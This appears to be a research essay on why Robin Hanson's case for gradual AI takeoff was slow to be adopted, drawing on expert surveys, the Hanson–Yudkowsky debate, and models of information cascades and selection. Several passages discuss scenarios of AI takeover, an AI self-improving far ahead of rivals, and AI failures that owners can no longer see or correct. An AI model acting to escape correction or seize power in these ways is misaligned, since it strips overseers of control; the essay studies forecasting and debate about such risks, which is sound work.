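The commenters' objection to the crossover was closer to Hanson's. They argued that projects often attract more effort as people get interested in them, without growing to rival the rest of the world. To show that AI would be different, Bostrom needed some idea of how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay, and they found his account too qualitative to supply either.

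Bostrom knew Hanson's work but used little of it on this question. The first chapter of the book, *Past developments and present capabilities*, opened with a series of growth eras much like Hanson's, each far faster than the last, but Bostrom then said that he did not "place much weight" on the pattern. The growth eras were also the part of Hanson's case least relevant to who would hold power after a takeoff. Bostrom gave a chapter to a world with many competing AIs and much of the rest of the book to a single project that gets far ahead. Hanson objected to that emphasis in his review, and people later disagreed about how much of Bostrom's argument for danger depends on a sudden jump.

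### What AI researchers thought

Outside this circle, the fast view had never been popular. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel also suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Hanson cited its report at Jane Street.

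The panel's scepticism was not a success for Hanson's arguments, though. Its members also doubted that a "singularity" was coming, whereas Hanson expected an economy that doubles every month. A LessWrong member who came across the panel's report late couldn't find any reasoning behind its conclusion.

The first Oxford poll did not ask how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 responses at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, a response rate of about 41% from a group they described as already self-selected. They asked when human-level AI would arrive, who would build it and how good or bad the consequences would be. Respondents mostly expected industry, academia or the military to build it first, and gave lower odds to small groups. These answers count against the scenario of a few programmers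 in a basement, but a large laboratory or an army could also pull far ahead of its rivals. A quarter of those who answered thought the first human-level AI would be close to a brain emulation, so Hanson's preferred route had some support among them.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, did ask about speed in their 2012–2013 survey. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such AI existing, and within thirty. The four groups gave these median answers.

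| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

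The overall figure overrepresents enthusiasts. People from the general-intelligence conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and two thirds of all replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply but got only three answers, too few to correct for this imbalance.

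Even so, none of the groups thought a jump within two years was likely. By one reader's count of the published answers, only 15 of 163 people gave it better than even odds. Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as weeks or hours. A jump within weeks is also a jump within two years, so anyone who gives the two-year version a 10% chance can't consistently give the faster one more than that.

The question is less useful for distinguishing Hanson's supporters from Yudkowsky's. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask whether one project would hold the lead, and they didn't define "greatly surpasses". If emulated people running at many times human speed counted, someone who fully agreed with Hanson could have given the two-year jump a high probability.

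In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, polled the association's Fellows, a group of senior researchers, on when superintelligence would arrive. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he wrote to 193 of them. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter answered "never". People who thought superintelligence was decades away, or impossible, may have had no reason to form a view about takeoff.

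AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), another survey from that year, had the best sample of the period. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with several colleagues, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter this time, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years of that point, and a 50% chance within thirty. These numbers are close to those the most-cited authors gave three years earlier, so there is no sign that researchers' views were moving in either direction.

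The same respondents gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for instance tenfold, within two years of such AI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Many of them therefore expected great acceleration but did not expect it to be abrupt. Grace and her colleagues also used Hanson's method of asking researchers how far their subfield had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, then projecting that pace forwards. So at least one of Hanson's ideas had reached people who worked on AI risk by 2016, though it was about when human-level AI would arrive.

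### Two readers from outside

The 2013 book also had readers with no stake in the dispute. Caplan, who taught economics at Hanson's university, agreed with him on Econlib (2013) that if a superintelligence came along, it would do so gradually and in a decentralised way. But Caplan did not expect a takeoff to happen, and he was surprised that Hanson took the idea of superintelligence seriously at all. He argued that clever people do not get steadily cleverer by studying intelligence, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. Readers replied that people can't edit their brains as an AI could edit its code, and that a process can level off far above the human range.

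Häggström took the possibility much more seriously, though he doubted parts of Yudkowsky's case. He really liked the post in which Yudkowsky defended unprecedented predictions by recalling earlier surprises, but it also reminded him a little of cranks who compare themselves to Galileo. He also took Hanson's Engelbart example further than Hanson had. Even if an AI's own thinking made up 90% of research and became very fast, the other 10% might limit overall progress. He granted that a clever AI might find ways to speed up the rest too, but asked why the users of word processors hadn't done so. His view is useful evidence because he understood Hanson's best objection and couldn't fully answer it, yet still found Yudkowsky's side somewhat more convincing.

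### Where acceptance was slow

Gradual views were slow to gain acceptance among the people who already took AI risk seriously, a much smaller group than AI researchers in general. They mostly gathered around Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and LessWrong. AI researchers in general showed no such delay. Most of those who answered the polls thought a very fast takeoff unlikely from the start, and nothing suggests that they got the idea from Hanson.

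The evidence about that group's main writings is fairly strong. Yudkowsky in 2013 and Bostrom in 2014 knew Hanson's objections well but still treated a fast takeoff as a leading possibility. Their readers' beliefs are harder to establish. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Alexander surveyed about three thousand readers of his blog, which overlapped heavily with LessWrong. At least 60% of them said they knew the debate about AI risk fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within thirty years at 7.3, and within one year at only 4.8. Alexander listed fast takeoff as one of the two weak links in the case for worrying about AI.

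The rating of 4.8 and the objections in the reading group two years earlier both suggest that the community had not simply accepted Yudkowsky's view. The rating has limits as evidence, because it is not a probability, it came from a blog's regular readers and not specifically from people who work on AI risk, and there is no figure from 2008 to compare it with. People who were involved at the time also remember opinion in 2016 and 2017 quite differently.

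In his poll, Alexander gave most respondents an introductory essay on AI risk and the rest an unrelated essay. Afterward, the average rating for a one-year jump rose from 4.8 to 5.2, while the rating for thirty years did not change. The essays that introduced newcomers to the subject were still making a fast takeoff seem more likely in 2016, though readers may have had plenty of doubts about it by then.

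## What in Hanson's case made it hard to adopt?

The simplest explanation for the slow uptake is that people who read both sides thought Yudkowsky had the better argument. That was a reasonable conclusion given what anyone knew in 2008, or even in 2013. Yudkowsky described how an AI might improve itself, and he could point to one example, the human species, which had gained enormous power from modest changes to its brain. Hanson did not publish his citation evidence until 2018, and he had defended Cyc. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, notes that by 2011 even Hanson conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. Even Häggström, who took Hanson's objections seriously, leaned towards Yudkowsky.

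Readers could also accept much of what Hanson said without changing their plans. Someone who after the debate put the chance of a sudden takeover at 5%, between the two men's figures, had conceded a good deal to Hanson but still had reason to prepare for one, given the stakes. When Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts in September 2019, Long said the official line of most people in AI safety was that the work had a small chance of mattering a lot. So continued preparation for a fast takeoff is weak evidence that people thought Hanson was wrong.

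Two months later, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, answered that interview at length in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (Byrnes, 2019). He disagreed with almost all of it on substantive grounds. In response to Hanson's citation evidence, Byrnes pointed out that citations are spread over many papers in mathematics too, yet in 2002 Grigori Perelman suddenly announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a century. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but until the proof appeared nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained.

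Byrnes thought a takeoff lasting weeks or months was reasonably likely, partly because, as Bostrom had suggested, an AI might gain quickly from the world's books and spare computers once it could use them. But he admitted he had not explained all his reasons and was not very confident in them.

Opinion was never unanimous, as the near-even vote at Jane Street showed. In a comment on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the LessWrong reader who found Hanson far more effective there wondered if this was because he summarised Yudkowsky's last point fairly before explaining why it did not persuade him. Hanson doubted that most people had weighed his objections. He told AI Impacts that Yudkowsky and others stopped engaging critics once they had funding and recognition. If he was right, some of the people who did not respond to his arguments had not considered them carefully.

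Readers could also dislike parts of Hanson's case without disputing that AI progress would be gradual. He argued from historical precedent, expected brain emulation first, thought other kinds of AI were a century or more away, and advised most people to wait.

### Reference class tennis

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about reference classes in 2005, on a mailing list for transhumanists. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of unprecedented events and counting how many came true. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) replied that Hanson had chosen this class with a good idea of what he would find in it. He asked why Hanson had not used all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky trusted this kind of forecast, called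 an outside view, only where the right comparison was obvious in advance, as when a team writing a school curriculum asks how long earlier teams took.

In *The Weak Inside View*, written during the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) explained where he thought each method worked. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. People planning a project much like earlier ones tend to be too optimistic, so they do better to ask how the earlier ones went. But he argued that both methods fail when something is new and its causes have changed. The best anyone can do then is to picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He would therefore say that faster minds would speed up Moore's Law, but not by how much.

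Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), citing an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the experimenters asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly answered one day before. A forecaster with records of many such students has good reason to ignore a new student's plans. But Hanson's growth series had only four entries (animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry), and they differ from one another far more than student essays do.

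Yudkowsky called the resulting kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to farming and industry and predicts that the whole economy will speed up together, while the other compares it to the origin of life and predicts a break with everything that came before. A LessWrong member had proposed a different class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none had ever come true. Trading comparisons like these doesn't settle the argument, because whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it belonged to the class that fits. Alexander parodies such arguments in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where one side argues that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle.

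Hanson objected in the comments that he had offered much more than a projection from a few growth rates. He saw the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and he asked Yudkowsky to check how useful the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been to other people.

Hanson was right that his case contained more than the growth series. His claim that most innovations are small draws on a much larger set of cases. He also had an argument from mechanism, which didn't depend on historical precedents. He told AI Impacts that a program of 100,000 lines might spend 90% of its running time on 100 of them. A brain runs everything in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A researcher could then understand nearly all of the tissue and still be missing most of what makes a mind work. If minds are like that, building one takes a great many separate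 steps, so progress would be gradual.

Yet Hanson often put the precedents first, and there is direct evidence that this lost him readers. In 2023 he summarised his views on AI risk in a post that opened with the growth eras. Liron Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, wrote that he could see the trend but did not know what rule allowed Hanson to extend it. Shapira imagined asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that people would work out what the blast does before deciding which trends were relevant, and that nobody would answer that earlier economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. Hanson replied that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change.

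Shapira had long shared Yudkowsky's view of AI risk, so better evidence might not have moved him either. But he remembered that Hanson had elsewhere used the history of software to argue against a sudden jump, and he regretted that Hanson had left that evidence out. He most wanted to examine it because the possibility of such a jump was central to his own position.

### Brain emulation

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander links the fading of Hanson's side to brain emulation. He writes that Hanson's ideas seemed a bit weird even in 2008. Machine learning then advanced much faster than emulation, which he thinks probably made Hanson's position "less relevant".

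People discussed emulation seriously in 2008 despite its weirdness. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main centres of work on AI risk, published a technical roadmap for it that year, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Hanson's reason for expecting emulation first was also fairly ordinary. He wrote in *Setting the Stage* that trends suggested it would take about two to six decades, whereas most older AI researchers thought directly programmed AI was many decades off.

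Emulation makes gradual progress easier to believe in one respect. A team can copy a brain with better scanners, cheaper computers and good models of brain cells, without discovering how intelligence works, which leaves less room for a secret insight to put one team far ahead. But Hanson's claims about small innovations and leaking secrets applied to technology in general. Emulation also does not guarantee a gradual takeoff, and Shulman had used it to argue for a sudden one.

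Hanson later made the case for gradual progress without relying on brain emulation. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) describes a future in which many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems improve no faster than customers can find uses for them, and they slowly take over one task after another. When 1a3orn scored the 2008 debate, he gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI before emulation. He gave Hanson credit for expecting AI designs to converge and improvements to pass easily between projects, neither of which has to do with emulation.

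The evidence that emulation turned readers away is mostly Alexander's recollection. Byrnes thought emulation very unlikely, but he did not dismiss gradual progress for that reason. He argued that emulated people would go on to invent fully artificial intelligence, so the same safety problem would come back. The Jane Street motion was not about emulation. The focus on emulation probably did more harm after 2016, when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulated people, while machine learning was advancing quickly. By then a newcomer could easily have taken Hanson's doubts about a sudden jump in AI for part of a forecast that was already going wrong.

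### A century or more

Four years after the debate, Hanson made his best-known estimate of how long it would take to reach human-level AI without copying brains. He had left AI research in 1993 and returned to one of the field's conferences in 2012. He guessed that in his own area, the use of probability in AI, researchers had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans roughly agreed. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go".

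Hanson kept adding answers from other researchers until 2017, and they varied widely. The estimate for AI that can explain itself to people was under 0.5% in twenty years, while one for natural language processing was 20%. Two specialists said that programs for solving systems of constraints had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. The answers also changed over time, and three of the last four people he added, from July 2015 onwards, had seen progress speed up within the previous few years.

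This was a weak sample. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that reviewed forecasts of human-level AI in 2016, listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a group chosen without an objective criterion. When AI Impacts applied Hanson's method to its 2016 survey, it got 36 years, but it got 142 years when it used only respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield. The method can therefore give a few decades or several centuries, depending on who answers.

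In 2019 Hanson still expected AI to take at least a century. He knew that researchers usually said 40 or 50 years when asked directly, but he did not trust those answers. He told AI Impacts that researchers in one survey gave about twice as long if asked when most people would lose their jobs, even though employers should replace workers once machines can do everything more cheaply. He thought people were overconfident about distant, abstract questions, whereas a researcher looking back over twenty years of work remembers every obstacle.

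A straight-line projection can be badly wrong even when progress is smooth. Suppose an ability has to grow a thousandfold and doubles every two years, which takes about 20 years. After 14 years it has grown 128-fold, about 13% of the way. Someone who projects that average pace forward will predict nearly another century, when only six years remain. Gradual progress is therefore compatible with an early arrival, and also with experts who think arrival is far away.

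Hanson used his belief in gradual progress to support his long timeline. He gave the example of an AI expected in about two centuries. If it depended on a single major discovery that could come at any time, the chance would be about 1 in 200 every year, including next year, which might justify preparing now. If it needed a long series of small steps and most were still to come, an early surprise would be far less likely. A reader could accept the premise about small steps and still think Hanson had misjudged how many were left. The AI researcher Ege Erdil now holds a similar combination of views. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives only about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, but that his median date for full automation is 2040.

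It is hard to find anyone who rejected gradual progress because of Hanson's dates. Byrnes privately thought there was a reasonable chance of human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, or at least within his lifetime, but he argued about takeoff separately. The dates can't explain the early reaction, since in 2008 Hanson was still saying "within a century". They mattered more to Hanson's advice about what people should do.

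### Advice to wait

Hanson had accepted in 2008 that some people should work on the problem, but in 2019 he mainly told AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put much effort into it. People would know more later, and they could do more then with resources they saved now. Engineers who look for failures in advance usually work from a particular design, such as the plans for a nuclear plant, and nobody had such plans for advanced AI. Hanson accepted that Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff would be a good reason to start early, but he thought it unlikely and had heard few other reasons to hurry.

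Bergal raised "field-building", the idea of training safety researchers now so that an established field exists when the world needs one. Hanson asked her to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said they could have done nothing useful, and that founding a field to study nuclear war would have been silly. He wanted some reason to think the world would need the field in roughly the time it takes to build one.

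Hanson thought some researchers should work on AI risk. A dozen might be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory, and they could set up a system to track progress and warn people when the time came. He was more bothered by how much AI risk occupied the people who think about the future at all, and would have liked to see a book that gave it one chapter out of twenty. He also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts had said for fifty years that the time for space colonisation was now, and he expected that people would be slow to believe it when it was finally true.

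Byrnes answered nearly all of this. He couldn't think what the other nineteen chapters would be about, because he expected AI to dominate the long-run future unless technological development stopped for good. He thought researchers were already making progress on problems such as how to make AI safe if developers build it with the methods of 2019, and how to define an AI with limited impact precisely enough for engineers to design one. He agreed that there would be even more to do later, but argued that some decisions could not wait. The world can fairly easily choose another design if researchers show decades ahead that one is dangerous, but it probably can't once working code is on the internet. He answered the charge of crying wolf by saying that in nearly everything he had read, the writers were careful to say that nobody knew when AI would arrive.

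Byrnes also described how a gradual takeoff could end in disaster. In this scenario, AI systems improve over a decade or two and cause worse accidents each year. People propose many fixes, but these either fail or make the systems less useful, so developers keep using the more powerful designs. If it takes N years to build advanced AI and N + 5 years to learn how to make it safe, gradual progress does not help. Hanson's case for waiting therefore required both gradual progress and people being able to solve problems about as fast as they appeared.

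He defended that assumption in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against takeovers by their own managers and officers, and liability insurance can pay bystanders for accidents. These answers are sensible where owners can see a failure and still have the power to correct it. People who expect danger without a sudden jump mostly doubt that owners will remain able to do both.

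The advice may well have made Hanson's case unwelcome to people who had committed themselves to safety work. Nobody in these exchanges gives that as a reason for rejecting gradual progress, but people seldom recognise such a motive in themselves. Hanson's later observations offer some indirect evidence for it. In 2019 he noticed that more people were distancing themselves from Yudkowsky's scenario, and by 2022 he was "honestly puzzled" that so many experts had done so and still thought the work urgent. Apparently they could stop believing in a sudden jump once that no longer meant abandoning the work. But they may just have found better reasons for the work, so this doesn't settle whether the advice had kept them from accepting gradual progress.

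Hanson's advice depended more on when he expected human-level AI than on his view that progress would be gradual. When Bergal described Christiano's attempts to find safety methods for systems much like those of 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that he had no objection to this work if such systems were likely to reach human level within twenty years, and that he only doubted they would. A reader who expected human-level AI by the late 2030s could therefore agree with Hanson about gradual progress and, by Hanson's own reasoning, start safety work immediately.

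## Did deference and selection keep the objections from spreading?

Hanson suspected that many people had rejected his objections without weighing them. Ben Garfinkel, who studied the risks of AI at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, later came to a similar view. In about 2019 he recorded a long interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published it as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

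Garfinkel at first found Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments quite convincing. He still supported more work on AI safety, but he no longer saw a reason to expect a huge jump in the abilities of a single system. He thought AI might take over one kind of task after another, while individual systems gradually learned to do more kinds. The first system able to do everything a person can would then arrive in a world already full of AI that beat people at most things. This is close to the future Hanson described in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*.

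### Why few people checked the argument

Garfinkel was bothered by how little careful criticism the older arguments had received. People were donating millions of dollars and changing careers partly because of them, yet hardly any sceptical expert had written a good-faith, point-by-point critique of *Superintelligence*.

He thought readers who noticed a gap in the argument often assumed that some expert had already filled it. They couldn't easily check, because people in the field kept some arguments in private documents. Readers could also see that many intelligent people accepted the conclusion, so it was natural to suppose that those people had tested it. But many of them may have read the same book and made the same assumption about everyone else.

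Garfinkel also thought the arguments were hard to refute because they used vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and "general intelligence". He compared them to Zeno's paradox. Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, since he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. The conclusion is clearly false, but it is hard to say which step fails without the mathematics of infinite series. A reader who felt that something was wrong with the case for a sudden takeoff might likewise have had no specific objection to write down.

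The comparison is a little too favourable to the doubters, because they couldn't watch a takeoff the way anyone can watch a runner finish a race. Their vague feeling that the argument was wrong might have been mistaken. But vagueness did make criticism less rewarding. When Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments, one listener recorded a long video reply objecting that several of them appeared in neither Bostrom's book nor the 2008 debate.

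If a shortage of good critiques was the problem, a good critique should have changed some minds. Garfinkel's interview changed at least one listener's mind slightly. Just after reading *Superintelligence*, this listener put the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months at about 50%. The estimate was 10–30% before the listener heard the interview and 5–20% afterwards. Most of the fall came before the interview, so the listener had found other reasons for doubt.

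The explanation fits Bostrom's book better than it fits the 2008 debate. Hanson published a detailed, good-faith critique, and Yudkowsky answered much of it.

### How a cascade forms

Economists have a model of how a group can agree on something that few of its members have checked. In an "information cascade", people set aside what they know because other people's choices look like better evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), mentions patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had turned them down.

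*An Information Cascade* (2010), a blog post, takes an example from a textbook by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg. An urn is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue, or two blue and one red. One at a time, students draw a marble, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then tells the class which colour he thinks is in the majority. A single draw matches the majority colour two times in three.

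The first student guesses the colour he drew, so the class can work out what it was. If the second student draws the same colour, he makes the same guess. If he draws the other colour, the evidence is balanced, and in this version he goes with his own draw. If both guess red and the third student draws blue, he knows of two red draws and one blue. Red is still twice as likely, so he guesses red. He would have guessed red whatever he drew, so the fourth student learns nothing from his guess. The fourth student is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after him.

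The class can settle on the wrong colour this way. The first two draws both point to the right colour with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both point to the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two students start again. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. If undecided students toss a coin instead of following their own draw, two cascades in seven are wrong, according to the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give.

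So a student who hears a hundred people say "red" should be only 80% sure they are right. If he saw a hundred draws, the majority colour would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. A student who treats the hundred guesses as a hundred draws makes the error Garfinkel described, in which readers take other people's acceptance of an argument as a sign that each of them has checked it.

A respected first speaker can make the group less accurate. If the first student is right 70% of the time and everyone else is still right two times in three, the second student should follow the first even when his own draw disagrees, and so should everybody else. The whole class then relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% when nobody had an advantage. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like the first student "fashion leaders". They note that judges in the Sanhedrin,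 the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

LessWrong's members knew about this danger from the start. The site's list of posts on *Information Cascades* includes a tool from March 2009 that hid each comment's author and votes. Readers could use it to judge a comment before learning whether Yudkowsky had written it.

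### How well the model fits

The takeoff debate differs from the marble example in ways that mostly count against a pure cascade. Yudkowsky and Hanson published their reasons as well as their conclusions, which is more like showing the class the marbles. In the model, people who can see all the evidence end up with the right answer. But people often pass on only one or two of the reasons they have heard, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a wrong cascade can then last forever. Few newcomers would have read all 730 pages of the debate, and most probably learned about it from a summary or a friend.

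The students also have to choose between two colours, which reveals less about what they privately think than naming a probability would. If a private doubt lowers someone's estimate of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 35%, other people can see the change and learn from it, and no cascade forms. LessWrong encouraged its members to give probabilities. But people also had to decide whether to work on AI risk or to fund it, and those decisions look more like the choice between two colours.

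Cascades are fragile, which allows a rough test of whether belief in a fast takeoff rested on little more than imitation. After two guesses of red, showing the whole class one blue draw is enough to make the next student's own draw matter again. Hanson presented a great deal of contrary evidence to the same readers in 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute released it for free in 2013. If people had mostly been imitating each other, this should have been enough to unsettle the belief. Either many people had reasons of their own, or they gave Hanson's arguments much less weight than the students would give one more draw.

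Yudkowsky and Bostrom had certainly thought for themselves, but deference was more likely among newcomers. Some first-hand evidence of it comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often take AI risk seriously. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a member describes hearing about AI risk in a local group and not being convinced. The writer liked the group and found this uncomfortable, so they came up with excuses, such as being unable to understand the subject or not talented enough to work on it. A doubter who reacts like this doesn't raise an objection, so the rest of the group sees one more person who doesn't disagree.

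Answering questions online after the interview, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that people in the movement had deferred too much and had often misjudged the views they were deferring to, because prominent members were more uncertain and more optimistic than others believed. One commenter remembered odd examples from 2016 and 2017 of people interpreting at length a brief, cryptic remark they had heard third-hand. At one point people around him were troubled by a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected human-level AI soon. Nobody seemed to know who these people were or how soon they meant. The commenter thought an online course in machine learning would have been a better use of everyone's time, including his own.

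These memories are mostly about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, much less about takeoff. The same commenter said opinions varied extremely widely even within the Future of Humanity Institute, whereas a cascade should produce agreement. He also said he had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought badly wrong, and had never discussed the disagreement with them. That kind of silence would also keep objections from spreading, even if nobody was deferring to anyone.

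Deference can also be sensible. In June 2022 Garfinkel returned to the subject in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he called it reasonable to defer to people one respects, especially for anyone who knows little about AI. But he wanted readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates less weight than they did. After a long discussion of the post, he wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Someone new to the future of AI in 2010 might reasonably have trusted Yudkowsky over Hanson, since both had thought about it for years but only Yudkowsky was working on it full time.

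### Who joined the field

Selection could have produced a similar result without deference. People who found the argument for a sudden takeoff convincing had a strong reason to work on AI risk, while people who did not could work on something else. The field would then fill with believers even if most people who heard the argument rejected it.

Selection could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people read about AI risk and 300 of them come to expect a sudden takeoff. If 10% of those 300 and 1% of the other 700 join the field, 30 of its 37 members expect a sudden takeoff. That is about 81%, compared with 30% of the readers.

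Selection would also hide the effect of a good objection. Suppose Hanson persuades 100 of the 300 believers before any of them has joined the field. The field then gets 20 believers and 8 doubters, so believers still make up 71% of it. Hanson has persuaded a third of the people who disagreed with him, but most of those he persuaded do other things instead of joining, so anyone who looks only at the field sees a small change in opinion and a smaller field.

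Arguments may be selected in a similar way. Yudkowsky's institute paid people to develop the case for AI risk. No comparable organisation paid people to look for flaws in it, and the sceptics had other jobs. Surveys found that most AI researchers thought a jump within two years unlikely, but few of them had any professional reason to write a long reply to Bostrom.

Members of the field have answered that selection is not the main cause. One LessWrong writer, replying to a critic who blamed it, agreed that selection tilts opinion on the site towards a fast takeoff. But he thought people had examined Hanson's arguments at length and found them weak, and that the arguments looked even weaker as AI advanced. When the critic complained of hostile votes, the writer pointed out that readers had voted the critic's comments up for quality while marking that they disagreed, which he thought was how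 readers should vote on a site that welcomes dissent.

This is a fair answer to the charge that LessWrong drove doubters away. It is weaker evidence about people who never came to the site, since they cast no votes. The writer was also judging Hanson with knowledge of AI systems that did not exist in 2008, so the reply can't show that people rejected his views for good reasons at the time.

There is better evidence that selection was incomplete. Someone who thought a sudden takeoff improbable could still join the field because of the stakes. Some who joined also disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute from early on. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Rohin Shah said he suspected that he and several other researchers, including Christiano, had chosen to work on machine learning because they disagreed with the institute's approach. That disagreement was about which research would help, and someone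 who expected a fast takeoff could share it, but it does show that people could work in the field while thinking its founders were wrong about something important.

Selection probably made the field more confident in a fast takeoff than its readers were, perhaps much more. But it can't explain why Hanson didn't persuade people already in the field, who had read him. The content of the arguments, or who was making them, matters more in explaining their response.

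### Hanson's standing

Hanson had worked in AI for years before he became an economist, so people in the field probably did not ignore him for being an outsider. He was a research associate of Bostrom's group, the Future of Humanity Institute, which had sponsored Overcoming Bias, and he had been arguing with Yudkowsky since at least 2005. People who read both him and Yudkowsky also took up other ideas of his with enthusiasm, such as prediction markets and the "Great Filter", his name for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space.

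Hanson was an outsider in a narrower sense, if an insider is someone who does AI safety research and accepts that the problem is urgent. He told people that most of them should wait. A reader could respect his intellect and still doubt that he had the field's interests at heart. People tend to listen differently to a colleague who points out a flaw in their plan than to a friend who thinks they should drop the project.

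In 2009, LessWrong split off from Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts moved to the new site and became its basic reading, while Overcoming Bias became mainly Hanson's blog. In 2008, anyone following the debate found both men's posts on the same page, often one day apart. A year later, a newcomer to LessWrong would find Yudkowsky's side of the debate among the recommended posts but had to follow a link to read Hanson's. Most of the discussion also took place on LessWrong now, because members could vote on each other's posts and reply publicly.

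The split probably mattered for people who arrived between 2009 and 2013, the year the institute put both sides back together in one book. It can't have mattered much for those who had followed the debate as it happened. LessWrong's members also remembered Hanson, and in 2011 they argued about whether he had won the debate at Jane Street. They knew he disagreed, though many newer members may not have known exactly why.

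### The flaws that LessWrong did notice

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, commented under Garfinkel's post that people on LessWrong had already noticed many of the problems with the classic arguments. He was responding to a suggestion in Garfinkel's slides that people had missed important problems until recently and should therefore worry about their ability to judge new arguments. Wei Dai linked to four of his own posts and comments, the easiest for him to find, and was sure that other people had written many more.

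Garfinkel agreed that he had not meant to say nobody noticed. He said Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. The writer Brian Tomasik had also published a reply to Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff.

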